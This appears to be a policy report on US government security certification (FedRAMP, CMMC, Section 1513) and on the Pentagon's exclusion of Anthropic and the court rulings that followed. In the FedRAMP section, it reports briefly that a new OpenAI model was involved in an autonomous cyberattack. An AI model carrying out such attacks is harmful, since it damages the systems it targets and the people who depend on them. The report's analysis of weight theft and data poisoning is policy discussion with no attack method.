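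The most thorough account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of government and industry experts. When someone logs in to an email service, the service issues a digital token so that the user doesn't have to enter a password for every page. Microsoft signs its tokens with secret keys, and its servers accept any token with a valid signature. The hackers had obtained one of these keys and could sign their own tokens.

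The stolen key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had intended to retire it in 2021. It should have worked only for consumer accounts, but another flaw made the servers accept it for business and government email as well. The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the theft, using a detailed access log available only with a premium licence. Microsoft later gave more customers access to such logs at no extra charge.

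The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Other cloud companies had safeguards that Microsoft lacked. Either FedRAMP did not require them, or its checks did not detect that they were missing. The Board recommended updating the programme and adding special reviews of authorized services after major incidents.

The intrusion shows that a company can pass the FedRAMP assessment while making basic mistakes with its most important keys. It does not prove that FedRAMP is useless, since nobody has compared break-ins at authorized services with those at similar unauthorized ones.

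### How Microsoft's GCC High was approved

Microsoft also sells a more secure version, GCC High, for some of the government's most sensitive unclassified data. ProPublica reconstructed FedRAMP's review of GCC High from internal records and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

The Justice Department approved Microsoft's GCC High for its own use in early 2020 and sent it to FedRAMP that April. FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing where data travelled between servers and where Microsoft encrypted it. Former reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail. Microsoft sent a general paper on its encryption strategy, then diagrams that the reviewers considered incomplete. After 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023 and told Microsoft to start again.

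Microsoft asked the Justice Department for support. At a meeting that December, the department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, backed the company and criticised FedRAMP's work. Microsoft hired her in 2025 and says the hiring had "absolutely no connection" to the decisions on GCC High.

A new director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team, which managed to examine only two of the many services in the package. The team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks, mainly because several agencies already relied on the product and a refusal would have disrupted them.

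GCC High had spread widely because agencies were allowed to use it during the review. Defence contractors such as Boeing had bought it too. A small supplier that failed to answer the same questions would have had no such customers to protect it. The threat of withholding an authorization therefore worked least well against a supplier with many customers, although its failure could do the most damage.

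A former reviewer told ProPublica that Coalfire and Kratos, the two outside assessors Microsoft had hired, privately admitted that they could not get the information they needed. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to tell it about concerns they were unwilling to put in reports to the companies paying them. FedRAMP's *3PAO Readiness Assessment Report Guide* includes one protection against conflicts of interest, which bars an assessor from inspecting a system on which it gave advice in the previous two years. But a supplier can still choose a different assessor. Huawei also paid for its inspectors in Banbury, but it could not take its products to a more lenient centre.

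Microsoft disputes much of this account. It says it provided "comprehensive documentation", fixed problems where possible and has since met the conditions of the authorization. John Bergin, its representative in the talks, said FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams and so could always find something missing. Kratos stands by its assessment and denies that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet. Bergin's complaint has some force, but it does not explain why the second team, which had set the diagrams aside, also lacked confidence in the product.

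In its defence, GSA says FedRAMP's job is to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves whether a service is secure enough. However, agencies often lack the staff to study hundreds of pages of evidence, which is one reason for having a central programme. Justice officials could also reasonably argue that GCC High was an improvement on the old government data centres. In 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain government systems, including GCC High. Microsoft's written security plan for the Justice Department had not mentioned foreign engineers, though the company says it had told officials about them. Microsoft ended the practice after the news reports.

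### FedRAMP 20x

GSA announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x in March 2025 and opened it to all suppliers in the summer of 2026. FedRAMP will accept no new applications under the old process after 11 June 2027, according to its *Propelling Change* (2026). Existing authorizations, which it now calls certifications, will remain valid until at least the end of 2028.

The main change is in the evidence suppliers provide. Under the old process, a supplier might write a paragraph about how it protects administrators' accounts, and an assessor would check a sample. Under 20x, the supplier reports on "Key Security Indicators", and software does as much of the checking as possible. For instance, software could test daily whether every administrator's account requires a second login step. An assessor still has to validate the evidence, and the supplier still pays the assessor.

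Suppliers no longer need an agency to sponsor them, which removes one of the main obstacles for small companies. FedRAMP has also replaced its impact levels with classes. Class A is a new entry level, and B, C and D roughly correspond to Low, Moderate and High.

The 2026 rules also give suppliers more discretion. For example, a control might require a company to disable unused accounts after a certain number of days. FedRAMP used to set many such values itself, but now generally leaves them to the supplier and encourages companies to compete on quality. In Tillipman's terms, part of the floor has become a discriminator. This can improve security only if agencies compare suppliers' choices and buy accordingly, which many lack the staff to do.

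FedRAMP has little capacity to make up for this. ProPublica reports that the program has about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. Former staff told ProPublica that the program was now little more than a rubber stamp. FedRAMP argues that automated evidence lets a small office handle many more services and track them better. It is too early to tell who is right, because FedRAMP granted the first full Class C certification under the new rules only in the autumn of 2026.

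### The priority route for AI and its results

In August 2025, FedRAMP began to prioritize chatbots that federal employees could use every day. FedRAMP (2025) set five criteria for priority. The product needed business features such as single sign-on, protection for customers' data, and proven demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the government's chief information officers. It also had to be available through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule and able to meet the 20x requirements within two months.

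FedRAMP put OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise on the list in September 2025, with a plan to complete a Low authorization by early November. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced a Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform, which lets programmers build OpenAI's models into other software. This took almost eight months from listing, much longer than planned but still faster than many suppliers had managed under the old process.

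A developer can also offer its models to agencies through a cloud host that already has an authorization. FedScoop reported in August 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had no FedRAMP authorization of their own. The High-level clearance Anthropic received two months earlier covered Claude on Amazon's government cloud.

The table combines these arrangements with the certifications listed by Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*.

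| Developer | Its own certification, early November 2026 | Through a cloud host |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform: Class C, from the 20x pilot | Microsoft's government cloud, cleared at High in 2024 |
| Google | Gemini for Government: Class B, from the 20x pilot | Google runs its own cloud |
| Anthropic | In process | Amazon's government cloud, cleared at High in June 2025 |

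Perplexity was the first company to earn a full Class C certification. It is best known for its AI search engine and is not a frontier developer.

A developer has far fewer FedRAMP requirements to meet if it sells its model through a cloud host. For example, Amazon runs Claude on its own machines and has to show that those machines are secure. Anthropic has to give Amazon a copy of the model, but it doesn't have to change how it protects the copies it keeps.

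### What the controls reach inside an AI company

FedRAMP's controls apply within a boundary, the set of systems that handle agencies' data or could affect its security. If a tax agency uses a certified chatbot, for example, access controls limit which of the developer's employees can open the agency's conversations. Logs record who opened them and can reveal intrusions, which is how the State Department discovered the one in 2023. If someone breaks in, incident-response rules require the developer to investigate and tell its government customers.

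Some of these protections also make the model harder to steal. The servers that run the model for the agency need a copy of the weights, so access controls and logging should cover that copy too.

The clusters where the developer trains its next model, and the copies of the weights that researchers use for experiments, are usually outside the boundary because they don't hold the agency's data. This matters even to an agency that cares only about its own data. In the 2023 intrusion, the key that opened government mailboxes belonged to Microsoft's consumer service. A developer's well-protected government service could similarly be compromised through a less protected system, for instance if an intruder tampered with a model during training.

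Testing for dangerous capabilities is also outside FedRAMP's scope, and none of the five criteria for the AI priority route mentions it. The only criterion that refers to "model information" protects the agency's information rather than the developer's weights. It requires that what a model learns from a customer's data stay in that customer's environment unless the customer agrees otherwise.

FedRAMP also does not decide whether a model is safe to release. It certifies a service, and the developer can later put a new model into it. When OpenAI announced its authorization in April 2026, the service offered GPT-5.5. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August the company made GPT-5.6 available to agencies through the same service, a few weeks after one of the new models had been involved in an autonomous cyberattack. The attack raised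 questions about the model's behaviour and OpenAI's release decisions, which FedRAMP's controls were not designed to assess.

FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) previews 2026 rules that bar agencies from adding security requirements for a certified service unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a "demonstrable need". This protects suppliers from dozens of conflicting demands. But an official who wanted better protection for model weights would have to justify the request at a high level, so FedRAMP's minimum requirements can also become the most an agency asks for.

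There is little evidence that the process has changed developers' practices beyond their government products. OpenAI says its security and engineering teams worked on implementing the indicators and collecting evidence, but it does not name a safeguard that it adopted because of FedRAMP. It also says it is narrowing the gap between its government and commercial products, so it still runs them differently. Four cloud suppliers told GAO that under the old process they had to perform functions such as finding and fixing software flaws separately for commercial and government customers. Because 20x focuses on commercial cloud services, it could make it easier to certify one product for both groups. Private customers would then get the same protections as agencies, but the training clusters could remain outside the boundary.

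## CMMC: certification of defence contractors and its planned extension to AI

FedRAMP covers cloud services, but much sensitive defence information is stored on contractors' own computers. A machine shop that makes a submarine valve, for example, has drawings that would interest a foreign navy. The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check how well such companies protect this information. In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to build security requirements for AI developers on existing frameworks, including CMMC. Less than seven months later, the Pentagon suspended the part of CMMC that relied on outside assessors.

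### What the three levels protect

A contractor's level depends on the information it handles. The table combines the Department of War's description with *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

| Level | What it protects | Requirements | Who assesses, under the original plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information, meaning unpublished details of a contract | 15 basic safeguards | The contractor, every year |
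| 2 | Controlled unclassified information, such as technical drawings | 110 requirements from the standards agency NIST, including staff training and two-factor login | An outside assessor for many contracts, the contractor for the rest, every three years |
| 3 | The same kind of information in high-priority programmes that attract sophisticated attackers | Further NIST requirements | The government |

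At Level 1 a contractor must meet every requirement. A contractor that assesses itself at Level 2 may initially leave some of the 110 requirements unmet, but must meet them within 180 days.

CMMC protects the government's information, so it does little to secure AI models. Controlled unclassified information is information that the government creates or possesses, or that a company creates or holds on its behalf. The weights of a model trained for the general market normally fall outside that definition. The contract rule in the Federal Register (2025) also exempts purchases that consist solely of commercial off-the-shelf products. A developer that sold the Pentagon the same chatbot subscription it sells to everyone else might therefore not need CMMC.

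### The evidence against self-attestation

Contractors that handle controlled unclassified information have had to follow NIST's requirements since 2017, but for most of that time the Pentagon relied on their own statements that they complied and audited few of them. The 2019 audit of nine contractors found basic controls missing. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation, according to CSIS. *Rulemaking by Memo* (McLaughlin and Rishikof, 2026) also cites industry assessments in which no company fully complied.

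These samples are small, and auditors may have picked contractors they already doubted. Full compliance is also a demanding test, since a company that meets 109 of the 110 requirements fails it. Even so, the results are consistent. MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, told the Pentagon that "in-person, independent audits" were a "fundamental necessity".

### From announcement to rule

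The Pentagon announced the first version of CMMC in 2019. After contractors objected to its cost and complexity, officials drew up a simpler one with fewer levels and more self-assessment. One rule established the programme on 16 December 2024, and a second let the Pentagon write it into contracts from 10 November 2025, according to the law firm McDermott's alert *FAR Council speeds up CUI Rules while DoW slows down* (2026).

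The Pentagon planned to introduce CMMC in four phases. Phase 1, from November 2025, relied mainly on self-assessment. In Phase 2, from 10 November 2026, many Level 2 contractors would have needed an outside assessor to read their records, interview employees and test some safeguards before they could compete for a contract. Level 3 assessments would have followed in November 2027, and the rules would have applied to all relevant contracts a year later.

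Many contractors sought certification before Phase 2. The Pentagon had projected that about 500 companies would earn certification in the first year. McLaughlin and Rishikof report that by June 2026 assessors had completed roughly five times as many Level 2 assessments. The early companies were presumably among the best prepared, but the numbers suggest that an announced deadline can prompt suppliers to act before it takes effect.

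### The suspension of July 2026

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, and its acquisition chief, Michael Duffey, suspended Phase 2 of CMMC and every later milestone. Davies wrote that CMMC was "structurally incompatible" with the need to add defence suppliers quickly (Ramish and Prince, *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, 2026). SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that government research had suggested Phase 2 would drive many businesses out of defence work.

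Besides postponing a date, the order allows Pentagon programme managers to ask only for self-assessments. Contracting officers must remove requirements for outside assessments from open solicitations and, at the next convenient modification, from existing contracts. The underlying security requirements remain in force, and the Pentagon still carries out some assessments of its own. McDermott points out that many main contractors already demand Level 2 certification from their subcontractors. The suspension does not cancel those private terms.

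McLaughlin and Rishikof doubt that the suspension is lawful. They concede that the Pentagon can slow a phased schedule, but argue that it cannot remove requirements from existing contracts without the public comment process it used to make the rules. They also argue that it cannot forbid all waivers when the rules let senior officials grant them case by case. They complain that the two memos discuss red tape at length and never mention China, Russia or espionage.

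A task force had 60 days to recommend changes and asked contractors for their views. According to Davies, as reported by Harper (2026) in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, there were more than 1,100 responses, and over half supported the pause and some reform. That majority is not surprising, because the stated purpose of the request was to "definitively reduce compliance and cost burdens", according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the government. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and so has an interest in their survival, supported cutting duplicate paperwork but defended the private assessment system.

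In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. According to *CMMC Pause*, by the security company Hive Systems, which sells CMMC services, these included clearer guidance for assessors, better labelling of sensitive documents, credit for work done under other security standards, and a narrower restart of Phase 2. As of 30 October, the Pentagon had approved none of these steps and had set no new date for Phase 2, whose original start date has now passed.

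Civilian agencies, by contrast, are moving toward broader requirements. Three weeks before the suspension, the council that writes federal purchasing rules proposed extending the requirements for protecting controlled unclassified information to nearly all federal contractors, who would have 72 hours to report an incident. The proposal uses a newer edition of the NIST standard than the Pentagon does, so a company that sells to both the Pentagon and civilian agencies might have to follow two editions at once.

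### Cost and capacity

The Pentagon estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first outside assessment at Level 2. The assessor would receive $31,000 of that, and the rest would cover preparation, documents and staff time. The Pentagon excluded the cost of the safeguards themselves, reasoning that contractors should have had them since 2017.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) included the cost of the safeguards and estimated a total of about $593,800 for a small contractor that needs an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that assesses itself. By these estimates, the suspension saves a contractor that would otherwise need an outside assessment about a third of the cost. The rest pays for security that its contracts already required, and a contractor that cannot afford it has probably been attesting to safeguards it did not have.

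Officials also said there were too few assessors, with roughly 100 available for 100,000 companies. McLaughlin and Rishikof reply that assessors had time to spare. Between November 2025 and June 2026, assessors issued 1,666 Level 2 certifications, but could have issued about 2,939 at half capacity.

That reply shows that assessors were idle, but there would still be too few of them to keep 100,000 companies certified. A certification lasts three years, so that would take about 2,800 assessments a month. The conservative estimate of capacity was just over 400, and even twice that would fall far short. GAO had already warned that the Pentagon had not worked out what to do if private assessors could not meet demand, and that frequent waivers could undermine the programme.

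The Pentagon could instead have reduced the demand for certification. CSIS found that main contractors were imposing Level 2 on small suppliers that handled no controlled information, in case they received some later. Agencies also label documents inconsistently, which leaves suppliers unsure what they have to protect. Both problems make CMMC more expensive without protecting more information.

The costs favour established contractors. A company seeking its first defence contract may have to pay for new systems and an assessment before it can compete, whereas an incumbent may already have a compliant network. CSIS suggests government loans to help with these costs, and Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already offer grants.

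Davies objects more broadly that "compliance doesn't equal security". An assessment records the state of a network at one time, and CMMC does not cover keeping a production line running during an attack. Both criticisms are fair, but a self-assessment has the same defects and is easier to falsify. Neither side has estimated how much theft outside assessments prevent, so the claim that these assessments cost more than they protect remains unproven.

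### Fraud settlements

Without outside assessors, the Pentagon depends more on the threat of penalties under the False Claims Act. Ramish and Prince expect the suspension to increase contractors' risk of liability, because the government will rely more on what contractors say about themselves.

Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* cites settlements of $4.6 million by MORSE Corp, a Massachusetts defence contractor, and $875,000 by Georgia Tech Research Corporation. A company can be liable for the false statement even if nobody broke into its systems. MORSE had reported a score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant hired by MORSE later put the true score at −142, and the company did not correct its report for almost a year, according to the Justice Department.

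How well such penalties can replace inspection depends partly on how likely cheating is to be caught. Suppose a contractor could save the SBA's $388,600 by attesting to safeguards it never installed. If it expected to pay $4.6 million when caught, cheating would save money on average as long as the chance of being caught was below about 8%. With a penalty of $875,000, the threshold would be about 44%. This rough calculation ignores legal fees, lost contracts and ordinary honesty, all of which discourage cheating. But with tens of thousands of contractors and few government inspectors, many companies could reasonably expect never to be checked.

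### Section 1513: extending the framework to AI

Section 1513 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 would address the gap CMMC leaves around AI models. It requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and then to make contractors follow it (US Congress, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The framework must cover theft, tampering, data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) and incident reporting. It should extend existing programmes such as CMMC as far as possible.

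Section 1513 defines an AI system to include the model weights, the source code, the training data, details of the methods and algorithms, and the software used to evaluate the system. FedRAMP's controls usually cover only the systems that handle agencies' data. Under Section 1513, the Pentagon could also regulate the copy of a model that a developer keeps for its own researchers, for instance by limiting access to a few vetted employees.

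The framework must prioritise the most capable AI systems, which are likely to attract the most capable attackers. Its strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", the computers the government uses for intelligence, military command and weapons.

Two definitions limit this reach. A system is covered only if the Pentagon has acquired it, so a more powerful model still in training would not be covered. The duties apply to companies that have a contract or other agreement with the Pentagon, so a developer whose model reaches the military only through another company's product might not be bound by them, unless that company passed the conditions on.

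Congress also told the Pentagon to weigh the security benefits against the harm of slowing AI development. This is sensible, but it lets officials conclude that almost any burdensome requirement would slow development too much. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, contrast the provision with a January 2026 strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that "speed wins" and ranked the risk of moving too slowly above that of imperfect alignment. They expect Congress will have to press the Pentagon to take the security benefits seriously.

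The section sets no deadline for the framework. The only fixed date was 16 June 2026, when the Pentagon was due to update the congressional defence committees on its progress. The law does not require the Pentagon to publish the update, and there appears to be no public record of whether it delivered one. Four weeks after the due date, the Pentagon suspended Phase 2 of CMMC. The suspension does not repeal CMMC, so the Pentagon can still build on it, but an AI framework built on the current version would rely mostly on developers' own statements.

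Committee drafts of the fiscal 2027 defence act included provisions on AI procurement, autonomous weapons and adversaries' AI capabilities, according to Basumallik and colleagues.

### Protection against state attackers

CMMC Level 2 would be cheap for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, but protecting model weights from a foreign intelligence service is much harder. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, described 38 ways to attack them, including bribing employees and compromising suppliers. It recommended that developers keep the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and give fewer people access. According to the report, withstanding the most capable states would take years of further work and help from national security agencies.

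A later RAND report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), considered how to get developers to do such work. The researchers studied seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government and the AI industry. They noted that some developers had made voluntary security commitments, but that competition and inconsistent practices raised doubts about leaving security to developers. They then compared four approaches.

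| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law that binds all developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Authorization for developers that sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgments rather than measurements. The researchers gave authorization for federal sales only a medium rating because a developer can avoid it by not selling to the government, and might choose not to sell if the requirements are strict. In their comparison, only a binding law offered defence against state attackers.

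Section 1513 calls for protection close to that standard, but it relies on contracts that developers can decline. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was tiny compared with its revenue, and no developer would rebuild its research network for a sum like that alone. A developer might do so to protect its trade secrets, or to keep much larger government sales in future. In either case, the Pentagon's demand could speed up work the developer already had reasons to do.

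The government can also make strong security cheaper. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving developers access to its personnel vetting and penetration testing, in which friendly experts try to break in. This could help most against state attackers, because the government has experience with them and intelligence about them that private companies lack.

Mitch and colleagues also found that security regimes work less well when institutional capacity, clarity of requirements, verification or enforcement is weak. The suspension of Phase 2 left CMMC's requirements and penalties in place but removed most of the planned verification. Section 1513 describes requirements in some detail and leaves the Pentagon to decide who will check compliance.

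### The secure-software attestation

In January 2026, the government withdrew another security requirement, that its software suppliers sign attestations about their development practices. In 2020, Russian hackers broke into several federal agencies by hiding malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a Texas software company. President Joe Biden's cybersecurity order of May 2021 directed the government to demand safer development practices from its software suppliers. The White House budget office, OMB, then told agencies to obtain these attestations from each supplier, and agencies began collecting them in 2024.

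For example, a senior company official had to attest that the company kept the systems it used to build software separate from its other systems and checked the product for known flaws. Suppliers could submit an outside assessment instead.

The attestation form applied to cloud software as well as installed programs and covered how a company makes its product, so it was potentially more useful for AI than a certificate for the finished service. In 2024 NIST published a companion guide that extended the underlying practices to AI development, including the protection of model weights, but the form never required suppliers to follow it.

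OMB withdrew the general attestation requirement less than two years after agencies started collecting forms, arguing that it put paperwork ahead of real investment in security. Individual agencies may still ask for the attestation, so suppliers may face different requirements from different agencies instead of one government-wide minimum. Few agencies could check what suppliers had signed, so it is hard to tell whether the requirement improved suppliers' software or whether withdrawing it made anything worse.

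### What reversals do to investment

A supplier deciding whether to invest in certification has to guess whether the rule will survive. Suppose a small company expects $150,000 in profit from contracts it would lose without an outside assessment, which the Pentagon estimates would cost $102,000. If the requirement is certain to take effect, paying for the assessment makes sense. If the company sees only a 60% chance of that, the expected gain falls to $90,000, which is less than the assessment costs, and it does better to wait.

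Contractors who delay certification can then help defeat the rule. Assessors sit idle, few companies are ready as the deadline approaches, and officials conclude that enforcing the rule would disrupt too many contracts. The companies that certified early have spent money their competitors saved. McLaughlin and Rishikof argue that the Pentagon should at least have weighed the losses of contractors and assessors who relied on its published schedule.

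This argument supports changing rules carefully, but it doesn't justify keeping a bad one. A requirement that costs more than its protection is worth wastes money for as long as it lasts, however much suppliers have already spent on it. The losses from reversing a rule also vary. Two-factor login still keeps intruders out after the government stops checking for it, and the Pentagon still requires contractors to provide that protection. The fee for an outside assessment is harder to recover, although a certificate may help a subcontractor win work from a main contractor that still asks for one.

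Frontier developers face a similar decision about Section 1513, with more money at stake and less information. Redesigning a training network to resist attacks by a foreign state could take years, and the Pentagon has published neither the requirements nor a date. A developer that does this work early is probably doing it for reasons other than Section 1513. But the Pentagon's case for suspending Phase 2 applies poorly to these companies. Only a handful of developers train the most capable models, so a small government team could inspect them all, and none is so small that an assessment would be a serious expense.

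## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

CMMC and FedRAMP require suppliers to add protections, but the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove two limits on the use of its model and excluded the company for refusing. A federal court in California struck down the exclusion under one law in August 2026, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it under another a month later.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

Anthropic had loosened its terms for the Pentagon before the dispute began. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the policy in force in January 2026 let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack people without a human decision.

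Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He also thought surveillance law had not kept up with AI. For example, US agencies can often buy phone-location records from data brokers without a warrant. A model might be able to study such records for millions of people, which analysts could never do by hand.

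In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon told the company to replace its usage restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two. In a strategy memo on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that "speed wins" and required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

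The Pentagon's spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The argument was therefore largely about who would set the limits.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as indispensable.

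Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have forced Amazon, which sells cloud services to the Pentagon, to stop hosting Claude for all customers.

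Civilian agencies began cutting off access the same day. Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March, and on 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The order also applied to defence contractors' work for the Pentagon.

Negotiations were still under way on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against Anthropic two days earlier, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

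### Two laws on supply-chain risk

Hegseth relied on two laws. Both let him exclude a supplier without the usual debarment procedure, but only if he finds that this is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on Pentagon systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
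| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What it protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence and military command | A wider range of information technology |
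| Where a supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

*Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that under Section 4713 the supplier has 60 days from the notice to file a petition. The law also requires notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion takes effect, but Hegseth used its exception for urgent national security needs.

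Lawfare found only one publicly reported use of either law before the Anthropic case, a September 2025 order that excluded Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup and security software, from sensitive intelligence work. Anthropic appears to have been the first American company to receive such a designation. DHS later used the 2018 law against DeepSeek.

### The California judgment

Judge Rita Lin heard the challenge under Section 3252. She issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August.

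Michael's four-page memo was the government's entire written rationale. It warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could do neither, and the government did not rebut that evidence. A deployed Claude model does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. To update Claude, Anthropic has to supply a new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before approving.

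The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, because the company might secretly build its own moral and policy views into a future version of Claude.

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. The memo was direct evidence of this, because it said the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first and did not fit the definition in Section 3252. Hegseth had no authority under that law to order contractors to boycott Anthropic in their other business.

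Her ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy anything. She wrote that it was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit reviewed the designation under Section 4713 and on 8 April refused to suspend it while the case continued. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military technology during an active conflict.

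On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. The case depended on the phrase "otherwise manipulate", which ends the law's list of harmful acts. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. Neither definition requires bad intent. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court.

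The D.C. Circuit majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). But it noted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. Anthropic's inability to access deployed models was not decisive, because the Pentagon could not keep using models "trapped in amber" and would eventually need new versions.

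The judges also accepted that Hegseth did not have to examine every contractor's possible uses of Claude before breaking with the company completely. They held that any failure to give Anthropic advance notice was harmless, because the company later saw the evidence, responded to it and lost its request for reconsideration on 3 June.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that the law covered intentional subversion through deception, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked.

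Henderson's reading seems to fit the law's purpose better. Under the majority's definition, a software company that sells 500 licences and blocks the 501st user is manipulating its product to deny its use. The requirement that an exclusion be necessary for national security would rule out most such cases, but courts defer heavily to the Pentagon on that question. The majority's best support is that Congress wrote "any person" in the 2018 law after writing "an adversary" in the 2010 law.

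The two courts can both be right about the definitions. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower wording of Section 3252. The courts disagree more directly about the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, regardless of the company's public statements. Lin relied partly on the government's statement that it would have worried about secret changes to Claude whatever its contractual rights. She inferred that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment just by accepting the terms on 27 February.

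The refusal is enough to explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why the Treasury and the housing finance agency had to stop too, since neither had a dispute with Anthropic over weapons.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its main objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026), is that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The company also argues that it received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations do.

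*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) supports its reading of the law with congressional records, which Frazier thinks the majority neglected when it relied on a dictionary instead. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians also urged the court to take the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

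The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that sided with the executive. The designation under Section 4713 remains in effect for now.

### Refusing a supplier and calling it a threat

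The Pentagon has good reasons not to depend on a supplier that may refuse to support some of its missions. A commander who plans an operation around an AI system needs to know it will work. Michael told the California court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. An officer responding to a missile attack might have only minutes. Anthropic's executives would also be making a military decision that voters could not hold them responsible for.

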